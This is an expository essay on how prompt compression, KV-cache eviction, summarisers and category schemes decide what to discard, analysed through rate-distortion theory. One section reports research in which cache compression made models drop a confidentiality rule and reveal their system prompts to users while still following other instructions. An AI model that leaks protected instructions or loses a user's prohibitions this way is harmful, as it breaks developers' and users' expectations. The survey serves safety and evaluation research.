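A small language model estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. The method adds up the token scores in each phrase and deletes phrases whose totals fall below a chosen percentile. The reader's knowledge of language serves as decoder side information.

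The distortion measure behind this score is close to log loss on the text, which weights every bit equally. Suppose the small model gives "not" a probability of ¼ after "do", and gives a customer's surname a probability of 1 in 30,000. The "not" scores 2 bits and the surname about 15, so the "not" is deleted first. The remaining instruction is still grammatical, so a reader can't tell from the grammar that a word is missing. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that perplexity, which is based on average surprisal, reflects how predictable language is rather than how much a task depends on it.

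Selective Context's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Li and colleagues compared a model's answers after deletion with its answers to the full text. When they removed half the content, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, fell only from 0.909 to 0.887, while BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, fell from 0.347 to 0.179. Neither score measures whether a particular condition survived.

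*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also deletes tokens with low surprisal but does not rely on surprisal to protect instructions. It divides a prompt into an instruction, worked examples and a question, and by default aims to keep 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question. The examples get the rest of the token budget. If a 1,000-token prompt has a 100-token instruction and a 50-token question, and the target is 200 tokens, the instruction and question take 85 + 45 = 130. That leaves 70 tokens for 850 tokens of examples, or about 8% of them.

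The judgement that instructions matter thus came from the developers, not from the surprisal score, and it affects only instructions that somebody has labelled. A rule that a user mentions halfway through a conversation would be kept only if its surprisal were high enough. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) proposes a weighted score for how many of a prompt's instructions survive compression, but it assumes the weights rather than measuring them.

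A later version, *LongLLMLingua* (2023), takes the question into account, which helps only if the score uses the question well. In the binary-string test, doing so had mixed effects, and the query-aware version was markedly worse than plain LLMLingua at counting switches.

### Deletions learned from another model

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *LLMLingua-2* that surprisal uses only the text before a token and was never designed to identify what a compressed prompt should keep. They replaced it with a small classifier trained on GPT-4's deletions from meeting transcripts. They told GPT-4 to remove only "unimportant words", without rewording, reordering or adding anything, and gave it at most 512 tokens at a time because it cut long passages too heavily. A program then labelled each original word as kept or discarded, and the classifier learned to predict these labels. A word's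 importance score is the classifier's estimated probability that the word should be kept.

Nobody defined "unimportant", so GPT-4's interpretation of the word determined the distortion measure. In one of the paper's examples, a city manager recommends three resolutions, one for each of three programmes. The shortened text keeps "three resolutions" but omits the Victory Pace programme. A classifier trained on labels like these would learn to make similar omissions.

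LLMLingua-2 worked well for questions about meetings. GPT-3.5 answered 86.9% correctly from transcripts compressed to about a third of their length, compared with 87.8% from the full transcripts and 66.3% after compression with Selective Context. But in tests with an inbox agent, LLMLingua-2 kept almost none of the users' rules. The score doesn't depend on the later task, and a word's importance in a council meeting may be a poor guide to its importance in an instruction. The classifier takes little compute to run. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026) lists a model of 355 million parameters for LLMLingua-2 and one of 7 billion for LLMLingua.

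### Attention received

Cache eviction methods use a signal from inside the model doing the task. To produce each new token, a language model compares a query vector with the stored key of every earlier token. The results become attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each earlier token's stored value contributes. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found that in almost all layers of the model they examined, more than 95% of these weights were negligible. Their method, H2O, adds up the attention each token has received so far, keeps the tokens with the highest totals along with the most recent ones, and evicts the rest.

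The accumulated attention totals were closely correlated with how often words occur together in text. Surprisal is higher for rare words, so the same word can rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on the other. Accumulated attention also reflects only past use. A condition on deleting emails may receive little attention while the agent is still sorting them, and H2O may evict it before the first deletion.

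*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores tokens using only the attention they receive from the last stretch of the prompt, called the observation window. If that stretch contains a question, the score reflects how useful a token is for answering it. Different parts of the same document scored highly under different instructions. SnapKV also keeps the neighbours of high-scoring tokens, because otherwise a model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and hallucinate the remaining digits.

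### When the question comes after compression

Many benchmarks place the question in the prompt before compressing it, but an assistant that reuses its cache from one day to the next has to evict entries before it sees the question. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, measured the difference this makes. They built 100 thirty-round conversations in which a user made everyday requests, mentioned two personal facts in passing, such as an allergy or a medication, and asked about those facts at the end. They used Qwen2.5-7B and let the eviction methods keep 20% of the cache.

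The model recalled 97% of the facts with the full cache, so it could answer when it had the information. With SnapKV, it recalled 83% when the question was visible during eviction but only 1% when the question was hidden. With H2O, recall fell from 8.5% to zero. In an easier test, where the planted facts stood out more from the surrounding text, recall with H2O was 17% with the question hidden. Using a language model's guess at the future question as SnapKV's observation window raised recall to only 9%.

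H2O did not rank the facts especially low. The cache held about 161 blocks of eight tokens, of which a 20% budget kept 32. The opening tokens and the most recent ones took about 25 of those places, leaving about seven for blocks chosen by score. The blocks containing the facts ranked between 16th and 59th. Recall returned only when the budget was large enough to reach them:

| Share of cache kept | Places filled by score | Recall with H2O |
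|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 7 | 0% |
| 40% | 39 | 43% |
| 60% | 71 | 80% |
| 80% | 103 | 96.5% |

The retention rate was therefore zero at 20% because too many other blocks scored higher, not because the allergy had a negligible score. Varying the budget showed an ordering that a single budget could not, although a method that has to keep 80% of the cache saves little memory.

The conversations came from templates and the main model was small, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the collapse recurred in a simpler test on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3-8B, recall was low with SnapKV even when the question was visible. When the compressed assistant failed, it nearly always asked the user to repeat the fact instead of inventing one. The user can then restate a forgotten allergy, but an agent that has lost a prohibition may have no reason to ask about it.

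### Prompts with several instructions

After its cache is compressed, a model can stop following one instruction in a prompt while still following another. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using instructions that a program could check. Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, Llama almost always followed instructions about language under light compression but soon stopped as compression increased. The decline began earlier in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one, so the difficulty of the instructions does not fully explain it.

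The main experiment used system prompts, the text that a developer places before a user's messages. Each contained a confidentiality rule, which told the model not to disclose its instructions, followed by a directive about how to carry out the user's request. The confidentiality rule failed first: at high compression, models still followed the directive but revealed its text when a user asked for it. At very high compression the leaks decreased again, because the models had lost the text they would have leaked. A test that measured only how well the models followed the directive would have shown little wrong.

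The methods that best preserved the directive had evicted more of the confidentiality rule. Chen and colleagues suggest a different reason for each method. StreamingLLM favours the last tokens in the prompt. SnapKV scores tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, which here was part of the directive. In their version of H2O, a token's score is the average attention it receives from all later tokens. Tokens tend to receive most of their attention from nearby text, so the same words score lower when they come earlier. For example, a token that receives a weight of 0.05 from each of the next ten tokens and nothing afterwards averages 0.025 if twenty tokens follow it, but 0.005 if a hundred do.

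K-Norm and TOVA behaved differently. K-Norm, which evicts tokens with large key vectors, tended to keep earlier text. TOVA, which uses attention from the final token alone, favoured the confidentiality rule in either position. Chen and colleagues speculate that the rule's commanding language attracts attention, and they present all these explanations as hypotheses.

Reversing the two instructions tests whether the scores reflect content. When the directive came first, the models' ability to follow it declined quickly, although the pattern did not fully reverse and varied with the method and model. StreamingLLM is a real example of the faulty compressor that cut off text by position, so the inverse formula would assign low distortion to losing whichever instruction came first.

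Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One protects a chosen passage from deletion, here the words that forbid disclosure and specify a refusal. The other, "fair eviction", keeps the same fraction of each instruction. They scored each remedy by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, both on scales from 0 to 1. For StreamingLLM on Llama, protection scored 0.20 and fair eviction 0.22. For H2O, they scored only 0.02 and 0.006. Weighting the two outcomes equally is a choice of distortion measure, and a developer who cared mainly about confidentiality would give leakage more weight.

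Keeping equal shares of the two instructions isn't enough either. K-Norm treated them almost evenly, but it often evicted the wrong words within each, so the model followed both less well. The remedies also require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, which is possible for a fixed system prompt but much harder in a conversation that is still growing.

Later work has also modified the scoring. *AnchorKV* (2026) uses what it calls a refusal anchor to add a safety-related penalty to a token-importance score. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) identifies a general weakness in always keeping the highest-scoring entries. The procedure has no random variation, so an entry wrongly ranked low is evicted every time, and the error can be arbitrarily large. The paper also proves that finding the optimal set of entries is NP-complete, so a fast exact method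 for all cases is unlikely.

Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, found that protecting both ends of the prompt can matter more than the score used to choose which tokens to evict. Without that protection, models gave almost useless answers under all seven eviction methods tested, including random eviction. Eviction based on attention scores kept the first token, which received about 75% of the attention in one small test, but removed other tokens that mark where instructions and questions begin and end. Reserving 10% of the cache for each end restored 69–90% of the quality achieved without eviction on seven models, with a cache budget of about 13% of the prompt. With both ends protected, the choice of score made much less difference.

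That protection covers the places where prompts usually put instructions and questions, so instructions that appear elsewhere can still be deleted. In the allergy experiment, about 25 of the 32 blocks kept were reserved for the beginning and end of the conversation. The facts came in the third and sixteenth of thirty rounds, and none of their blocks was kept.

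## Summaries under a shrinking word limit

A cache-eviction method can only keep or drop existing tokens, using scores that anyone can inspect. A model that writes a summary chooses its own words and produces no score that would explain why it left something out. Some researchers have therefore fixed a distortion measure in advance and calculated how short a summary could be under that measure. Others have given models smaller and smaller word limits and recorded what the summaries omit.

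### A lower bound for summarisers

In Shannon's theory the compressed form can be any string of bits, because a decoder turns it back into something usable. A summary has no decoder. People read it as it stands, so the distortion has to compare the summary itself with the text. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, build this into their definition. For a text T of length ℓ(T) and a summary S, the summariser rate-distortion function is

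R_S(D) = min (1/L̄) I(T; S | ℓ(T)) subject to E[d(T, S)] ≤ D

where L̄ is the average length of a text and the minimum runs over all ways of turning texts into summaries. They measure information in units of one token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, one unit is log₂ 30,000 ≈ 15 bits, the most that a single token can carry. R_S(D) is then a share of the original length. If it equals 0.1, no summariser can hold the average distortion to D while writing less than about a tenth of the text.

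The proof uses a counting argument: the number of strings of k tokens is finite, so a summary of that length can carry at most about k units of information. Most of those strings are gibberish. Fluent prose is partly predictable and carries much less than one unit per token, so readable summaries should fall well short of the bound. Arda and Yener leave the naturalness of summaries to future work.

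They illustrate the definition with four equally likely texts and four possible summaries. The distortions are:

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0010 | Text 0110 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A summariser that always writes 0 has a rate of 0.25, one symbol for every four, and an average distortion of 1.5. One that gives each text its own summary has zero distortion and a rate of about 0.56. The bound is lower in both cases. It is zero at a distortion of 1.5, because a summary that never changes carries no information. It is 0.5 at zero distortion, because identifying one of four texts takes two bits and each text is four bits long.

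To find the points in between, Arda and Yener adapt the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way of computing rate-distortion functions. It starts from an arbitrary guess at q(s | t), the probability of writing summary s for text t, and then alternates two steps:

r(s) = Σₜ p(t) q(s | t)

q(s | t) = r(s) exp(−β d(t, s)) / (sum of the same expression over all summaries)

The first line calculates how often each summary occurs overall. The second is the optimal-compressor equation that gave the inverse formula, but here d is known and the equation is used to find the probability of each summary. Suppose β = 1 and all four summaries start out equally common. For the text 0010, the weights are e⁻¹, 1, e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁵, so the summary 10 gets a probability of 72% and the summary 0 gets 27%. After the same step for every text, the overall share of the summary 0 has risen from 25% to 34%, because it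 is a tolerable substitute for all the others. The calculation repeats with the new shares until they stop changing. Each value of β gives one point on the curve. If texts differ in length, the algorithm runs separately for each length.

This is impossible for real documents. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ strings of only ten words, while CNN/DailyMail, the news collection that Arda and Yener used, has about 300,000 articles. They therefore converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that a language model produces to represent the text's meaning. They measured distortion as the squared distance between the article's embedding and the summary's.

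If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the bound depends only on their variance in each independent direction. An optimal code allows the same distortion c in each direction it encodes and ignores any direction whose variance is below c. For example, if the variances are 4, 1 and 0.25 and c = 0.5, the code uses ½ log₂(4/0.5) = 1.5 bits for the first direction, 0.5 bits for the second and none for the third. Under this measure, the first content to discard is whatever makes little difference to the embedding from one article to another.

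Arda and Yener compared the bound with three summarisers that predate current chatbots. BART and a version of PEGASUS, both trained on CNN/DailyMail, performed about equally well. Another version of PEGASUS, trained on a different dataset, did worse, and all three stayed above the bound. Arda and Yener conclude that squared distance between embeddings is a reliable distortion measure, but ranking three programs correctly is weak evidence for that. The curve is also wrong at low distortion, because it rises to infinity as distortion approaches zero, while a program that copies the whole article has zero distortion at a rate of 1.

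The bound also depends on how the articles are embedded. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in an article made the articles look so alike that the curve came out too low. The bound instead uses the embedding of a single special token. The embeddings are not rescaled to a common length, because rescaling changes the distances.

An embedding distance measures how much a summary loses but does not identify what was lost. One summary of a drug trial may omit the hospital's name and another the side effects, and both may be equally far from the original. A count of the questions that a summary leaves unanswered is easier to interpret. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025), by Gong and colleagues, plots the percentage of unanswered questions against summary length, which gives a practical rate-distortion curve for any summariser. The list of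 unanswered questions also shows what is missing, although someone still has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts.

### Tracking questions across five lengths

Peyrard (2019), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, objected that researchers had built summarisers without defining importance. He proposed a definition that combines redundancy, relevance and informativeness. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, instead tried to infer a notion of importance from how language models behave.

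They asked 13 models to summarise documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The models ranged from small open ones, such as OLMo 7B, to GPT-4o. The documents were of four kinds:

| Kind of document | Number | Average length in words | Questions tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of randomised clinical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 |
| Related-work sections of language-technology papers | 185 | 459 | 14 |
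| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 |

Trienes and colleagues picked these tasks because the models had probably seen few summaries of this sort in training. They prompted each model for a summary within the word limit, without suggesting what to include, and collected five summaries of every document at every length.

The analysis starts with GPT-4o, which reads sets of summaries and writes questions that most documents of the same kind should be able to answer, such as what condition a trial treated. The questions are meant to distinguish the long summaries from the short ones. A clustering program then groups questions that ask for the same thing in different words. Finally, the researchers merge overlapping groups by hand and keep one question from each.

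Next, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each question from the original document and splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. Answers average 6.5 claims for trials and almost 30 for meetings. Finally, an entailment model checks whether the summary supports each claim. If the summary supports three of an answer's four claims, the question scores 0.75.

Trienes and colleagues average these scores over all the documents that contain an answer. The resulting table, which they call a *content salience map*, has a row for each question and a column for each length. Each row shows how short a summary can become before the models leave out the answer to that question.

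The rows come from summaries that models had already written, so information that the models leave out at every length is unlikely to become a question. The questions also have to suit a whole class of documents, which excludes a condition that appears in only one document. A rule such as "don't act until I tell you to" would probably have no row.

### What the short summaries keep

For clinical trials, the models prioritized information in a clear order. Even ten-word summaries tended to give the study's focus and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency across the abstracts did not explain this order. For instance, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

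GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 preserved different amounts of information in summaries of the same length. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries of trials averaged 0.81 over all the questions, and Llama 3.1's averaged 0.71. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so both models lost a good deal of information even when they could use more than two thirds of the original length.

Trienes and colleagues ranked the questions by score in each of a model's five runs, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that the process behind the summaries is close to deterministic. But a baseline that selected content at random had a correlation of 0.92. Each score is an average over many documents, which removes most of the variation between runs, and random selection favours topics that a document mentions repeatedly. Much of the 0.98 could therefore come from the documents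 and the averaging rather than from a strong preference in the model.

Agreement on individual claims is a stricter test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same model scored about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other documents. So a model usually keeps the same facts from run to run, though its choices vary more when a higher word limit leaves room for minor details. Models from the same developer did not consistently agree more with each other than with other developers' models. Larger and more recent models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini.

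### Stated and revealed priorities

Trienes and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report their own priorities, which would make it unnecessary to infer them from summaries. They asked each model to rate the importance of every question on the list from 1 to 5, and repeated this five times with the questions in a different order. They then compared these ratings with the scores from the 200-word summaries, which matched human opinion best overall. The average rank correlation between the stated priorities and what the models kept was only 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

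Some of the mismatch is noise, since a model's ratings differed from one attempt to the next. The correlation between attempts averaged 0.45 and was highest for GPT-4o, at 0.76. By a standard approximation, that much noise would limit GPT-4o's correlation with any stable ranking to about √0.76 ≈ 0.87, but its actual correlation was 0.50. Noise therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the difference between GPT-4o's stated priorities and its behaviour.

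Eighteen experts rated the same questions, with three physicians covering the trials and five people with relevant training covering each of the other kinds of document. On average, their ratings correlated at 0.24 with the models' summaries and at 0.32 with the models' stated priorities. GPT-4o's stated priorities correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings (0.53) than its summaries did (0.25).

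Statistical results show the difference clearly. All three physicians gave them the top rating of 5, and one commented that a report without them was "lacking". The models rated them at 4.0. Converted to the same scale, the score for what the summaries kept was only 2.5. Trienes and colleagues give several such comparisons for the trials:

| Question about a trial | Kept in summaries | Models' stated rating | Physicians' rating |
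|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Main intervention | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Comparison between treatment and control groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How the study selected and divided participants | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The summaries gave far more room to a study's implications than the physicians wanted. One physician wrote that working out the implications was the reader's job. Astrophysicists reacted similarly to a study's broader context. The summaries kept it at 4.6, but the experts rated it at 2.4, partly because an expert could supply it. Information theory calls this kind of prior knowledge decoder side information. These readers can't supply the numerical results themselves. A newcomer to the field might well prefer the summaries as the models wrote them.

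### Does the order measure importance?

The salience maps come close to a rate-distortion experiment with several rates, but they record only omissions, and the inverse formula needs error counts in both directions. Trienes and colleagues describe the maps as a proxy for how models prioritise information. This assumes that a model short of space drops the least important content first.

Trienes and colleagues checked part of this assumption. If the models remove content in order of importance, a claim that appears in a 20-word summary should also appear in the 50-, 100- and 200-word summaries. All the models met this condition more often than random selection did, and stronger models met it more often than weaker ones. The models tended to write less than the limit allowed, and OLMo could not follow length instructions at all. The researchers warn that the results are less reliable for OLMo,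 Mistral and Llama 2.

This check shows that a consistent order exists, but not that importance determines it. A program that copied the first 10, 20 or 50 words of a document would pass perfectly, while a summariser with fixed priorities could fail. Suppose one statement takes ten words and is worth 6, and two others take six words each and are worth 4 apiece. With a limit of ten words, the best choice is the statement worth 6. With twelve, the best choice is the other two, worth 8 together, so the most valuable statement disappears even though its value has not changed.

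A summariser may also drop content early because it takes many words to state, like the rule with three exceptions or numerical results with margins of error. The scoring exaggerates this effect, because a summary that gives only the most important of six numerical claims gets one sixth of the credit. Length is a weaker explanation at 200 words, the limit used in the comparison with the physicians, because those summaries had room for most of the abstract. Even there, the score of 2.5 reflects an unknown mixture of low priority and long wording.

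The experts often disagreed with one another, so their ratings are an uncertain standard too. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trials, 0.26 for related-work sections and 0.16 for astrophysics. If experts share one underlying ranking and differ only by noise, a summariser that followed this ranking exactly would correlate with each astrophysicist at only about √0.16 = 0.40. Given that ceiling, the models' average of 0.22 is less poor than it seems. For trials, the ceiling is about 0.68 and the models averaged 0.25, so disagreement among the physicians doesn't explain the gap.

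For trials, the random baseline's correlation with the physicians was 0.31, slightly higher than the models'. For meetings, the baseline reached only 0.16, while four of the models reached between 0.51 and 0.59, nearly as high as the agreement between two experts. The overall average of 0.24 obscures this difference between trials and meetings. However, all these correlations are based on short lists. With 21 questions, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

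The physicians' ratings also differ from summaries because the physicians had no word limit and could give every question a 5. They rated each question for trials in general, after seeing one sample answer, whereas the models chose content for particular abstracts. Trienes and colleagues say that the ratings are not a gold standard and may not match how people write summaries. A better test would have physicians summarize the same abstracts under the same word limits as the models.

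Existing comparisons with human-written summaries measure quality rather than the choice of content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human-written summaries of scientific papers scored higher than the average model's for informativeness and faithfulness. Between the shortest third of the papers and the longest, the human lead grew from 0.18 to 0.54 points for informativeness and from 0.26 to 0.57 for faithfulness. The trial abstracts are much shorter than these papers, so results on them may understate how much models and people differ on long documents.

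### Later models

All 13 models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly generated summaries of each document at several lengths and counted how often each piece of information appeared. They too found that language models converge on consistent patterns of importance, which differ sharply from those of older summarisation methods.

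Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied shrinking word limits to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They asked 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and checked the answers against 243 arguments written by a professional debater. The models had no document to summarise, so the results concern which arguments the models include in an answer rather than what they discard from a source.

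Between 13% and 22% of the arguments appeared in at least half of a model's answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat this share as a measure of a model's stability rather than of which arguments it prioritizes, because the models with the smallest shares were also the ones whose answers varied most from run to run. A model that picked different arguments each time would have a small share however selective it was.

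In every model, the arguments that survived short limits also favoured the libertarian side of social questions and the left side of economic ones, by more than the small imbalance in the debater's list would produce. Models also differed in how much of the word limit they used. When the limit was 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 190 on average and Grok 4 wrote 107. Any comparison of what two models omit at the same limit has to allow for this difference in length.

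A study of readers' highlights suggests that models and people agree much more closely. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) collected 120 web documents from a platform where readers mark passages for their own use, as described in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*. At least twelve people had marked each document. The researchers asked models to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top 20%. Because readers tend to mark early and long sentences, the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position in the same document.

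GPT-5.4 kept 38% of the popular sentences and 20% of their matched neighbours. On the 92 documents where one reader had marked enough sentences for a fair comparison, that reader's choices predicted the popular sentences about as well as GPT-5.4's did. A word-counting method from 1958 had a little under half GPT-5.4's advantage. LLMLingua-2, used to select whole sentences rather than tokens, showed no clear advantage over chance.

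Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge the apparent conflict with Trienes and colleagues but do not resolve it. They note that highlights are not expert ratings, that the earlier study did not control for length and position, and that ranking sentences is a different task from writing a summary. The last difference may matter most, because a ranking is a stated priority, and GPT-4o's stated priorities matched the experts twice as well as its summaries did. GPT-5.4 could rank sentences much as readers do and still leave the most important ones out of its summaries.

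The model's advantage also depended on the wording of the prompt, and was only about half as large when the model was asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight as when it was asked which were important to keep. A distortion measure inferred from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and documents. No published study appears to have compared stated priorities, summaries and expert ratings for the models of 2026.

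## How models and people group words into categories

A common noun compresses what it describes. "Bird" covers robins and penguins, so someone who hears only "bird" can't tell which the speaker saw. Any set of categories discards the differences within each category, so it can be scored with a distortion measure. Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used such a score to compare people's categories with the way language models represent words. The models scored better, and the researchers concluded that models compress aggressively while people keep more meaning. However, the result depends on which distortion measure the score uses.

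### Scoring a set of categories

The human data come from three psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), in which participants rated how typical items were of a category. The paper reports a combined total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, although its category counts for the separate studies add up to 36.

Shani and colleagues compared the human data with word vectors from more than 40 models. The models ranged from Word2Vec and GloVe, older programs that give each word one fixed embedding vector, to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers took each word's vector from a model's input layer, and also from its later layers as it processed a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

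Models don't sort these vectors into categories, so the researchers did it with a standard algorithm called k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The score for any grouping C of the items X is

L = I(X; C) + β × (1/|X|) Σ |c| σ_c²

where |X| is the number of items, |c| is the number in category c, and the sum runs over all categories. A lower score is better. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that a category label conveys about the item. With every item equally common, it works out as

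I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |c| log₂|c|

The second term is the distortion. For each category, σ_c² is the average squared distance between the items' vectors and the category's centre. The weight β was 1 in the main comparison.

For example, suppose a single number represents each of four words: knife 0, sword 1, fork 5 and spear 6. Grouping knife with sword and fork with spear has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25, so L = 1.25. Four separate categories have no distortion but a complexity of 2 bits, so L = 2. One category for all four words has zero complexity but a distortion of 6.5, so L = 6.5. The two pairs therefore have the lowest L of the three groupings.

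### Broad agreement and weak typicality

The k-means groups resembled the human categories. Shani and colleagues measured the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance, and reported about 0.55 between models and people. The strength of this agreement is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists no value above 0.29 for the input-layer vectors. For the later layers, the researchers used whichever layer agreed best with people, which favours the models somewhat.

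BERT and other encoder models, which produce representations of text rather than continuing it, matched human categories better than much larger chat-style models. They also did better in a smaller comparison between model families with similar training data.

Within a category, the match with people was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's vectors reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues calculated the similarity between each item and its category name, then correlated the results with the human ratings. For the input layer, the correlations included these:

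| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The layers that separated categories best generally tracked typicality worse. In the layer where BERT separated categories best, its correlations with human typicality ratings were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. According to the paper's captions, a higher human rating means an item is *less* typical, so a positive correlation shows that a model agrees with people only if the researchers reversed the scale first, as they presumably did.

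These results concern distances between vectors, so they don't show that Llama would call a penguin the more typical bird if asked. GPT-4o's stated priorities differed from what it kept in summaries, and a model's vectors could differ from both its stated priorities and its summaries.

### Why people score worse

At every number of clusters tested, the models' groups had a lower L than the human categories. But the human categories don't come with vectors, so Shani and colleagues had to place the items in a vector space to calculate the categories' distortion. The paper does not specify which space they used.

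The choice of space could decide the result. People might group the knife with the fork as cutlery and the sword with the spear as weapons. In the space used above, where the knife and the sword are close together, these categories have the same complexity as before but a distortion of 6.25, so L rises from 1.25 to 7.25. In a space that put cutlery at one end and weapons at the other, the human categories would have the lower L.

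The choice of k-means also favours the models, because the algorithm minimises the same squared distances that the distortion term adds up. For a given space and number of categories, no grouping can have lower distortion than the best k-means solution. Human categories of about equal size can't make up the difference through lower complexity, because equal sizes give the highest complexity possible for that number of categories, so people can at best tie. This argument applies only when both groupings have the same number of categories.

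The score also has a problem with units, because it adds bits to squared distances. If all the numbers in the example were ten times smaller, the distortions would be a hundred times smaller. Putting all four words in one category would then score 0.065 and the two pairs about 1.0025, so the best grouping would change even though the words' relative positions had not. With β fixed at 1, the scale of a model's vectors therefore affects how detailed the best grouping is.

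Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories look inefficient because they support flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. If so, people are using a different distortion measure from the one in L, and a high L means only that their categories fit that measure poorly. Gastpar and colleagues showed that any code is optimal under some measure, and this applies to categories as well. Shani and colleagues describe their own metrics as "one lens among many". A low L also did not predict general ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

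### Colour names under a human measure

Colour allows a fairer test of human categories because researchers can measure how different two colours look without relying on their names. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed how speakers of American English and of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips.

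In the model, a speaker sees a chip and has a slightly blurred idea of its colour, represented as a probability distribution over all the chips, centred on the true one. The width of the distribution comes from published work on how far apart two colours must be for people to distinguish them comfortably, measured in CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect perceived differences. A listener who hears a word averages the ideas it could stand for, weighting each by how likely it is. The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's idea and the listener's. If the speaker had one exact chip in mind and the word covered eight equally likely chips, the distortion would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Blurring reduces this, because mistaking a colour for a near neighbour then adds little distortion.

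This is the information bottleneck with colour as the variable to preserve. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy and measured how far each language fell short of it. The average shortfall was 0.18, where 0 is optimal. When they measured complexity by the number of common colour words instead of information, the shortfall rose to 0.70. As with summaries, efficiency depends on the definition of rate as well as the distortion measure.

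The colour-naming researchers used the naming data to set their model's weight on accuracy and to estimate how often people need to mention each colour. They estimated these frequencies from some languages and tested them on others to guard against overfitting. They fitted the weight on accuracy separately for each language, whereas Shani and colleagues used β = 1 for all their comparisons.

*What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) measures distortion as the squared distance between a colour and the centre of its category. Shani and colleagues' distortion term has the same form, but they measure distances in a model's vector space, whereas Twomey and colleagues use CIELAB. Twomey and colleagues also inferred how often speakers of 130 languages need to refer to each colour, using people's choices of the best example of each colour word. On average,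 the need was up to 36 times greater for some colours, such as bright reds and yellows, than for others. Accounting for these differences made the predicted vocabularies more accurate, including on naming data not used to fit the model. Squared distance can therefore describe human categories well in a suitable space. Shani and colleagues' score assumes that all items are equally common, which may put human categories at a further disadvantage.

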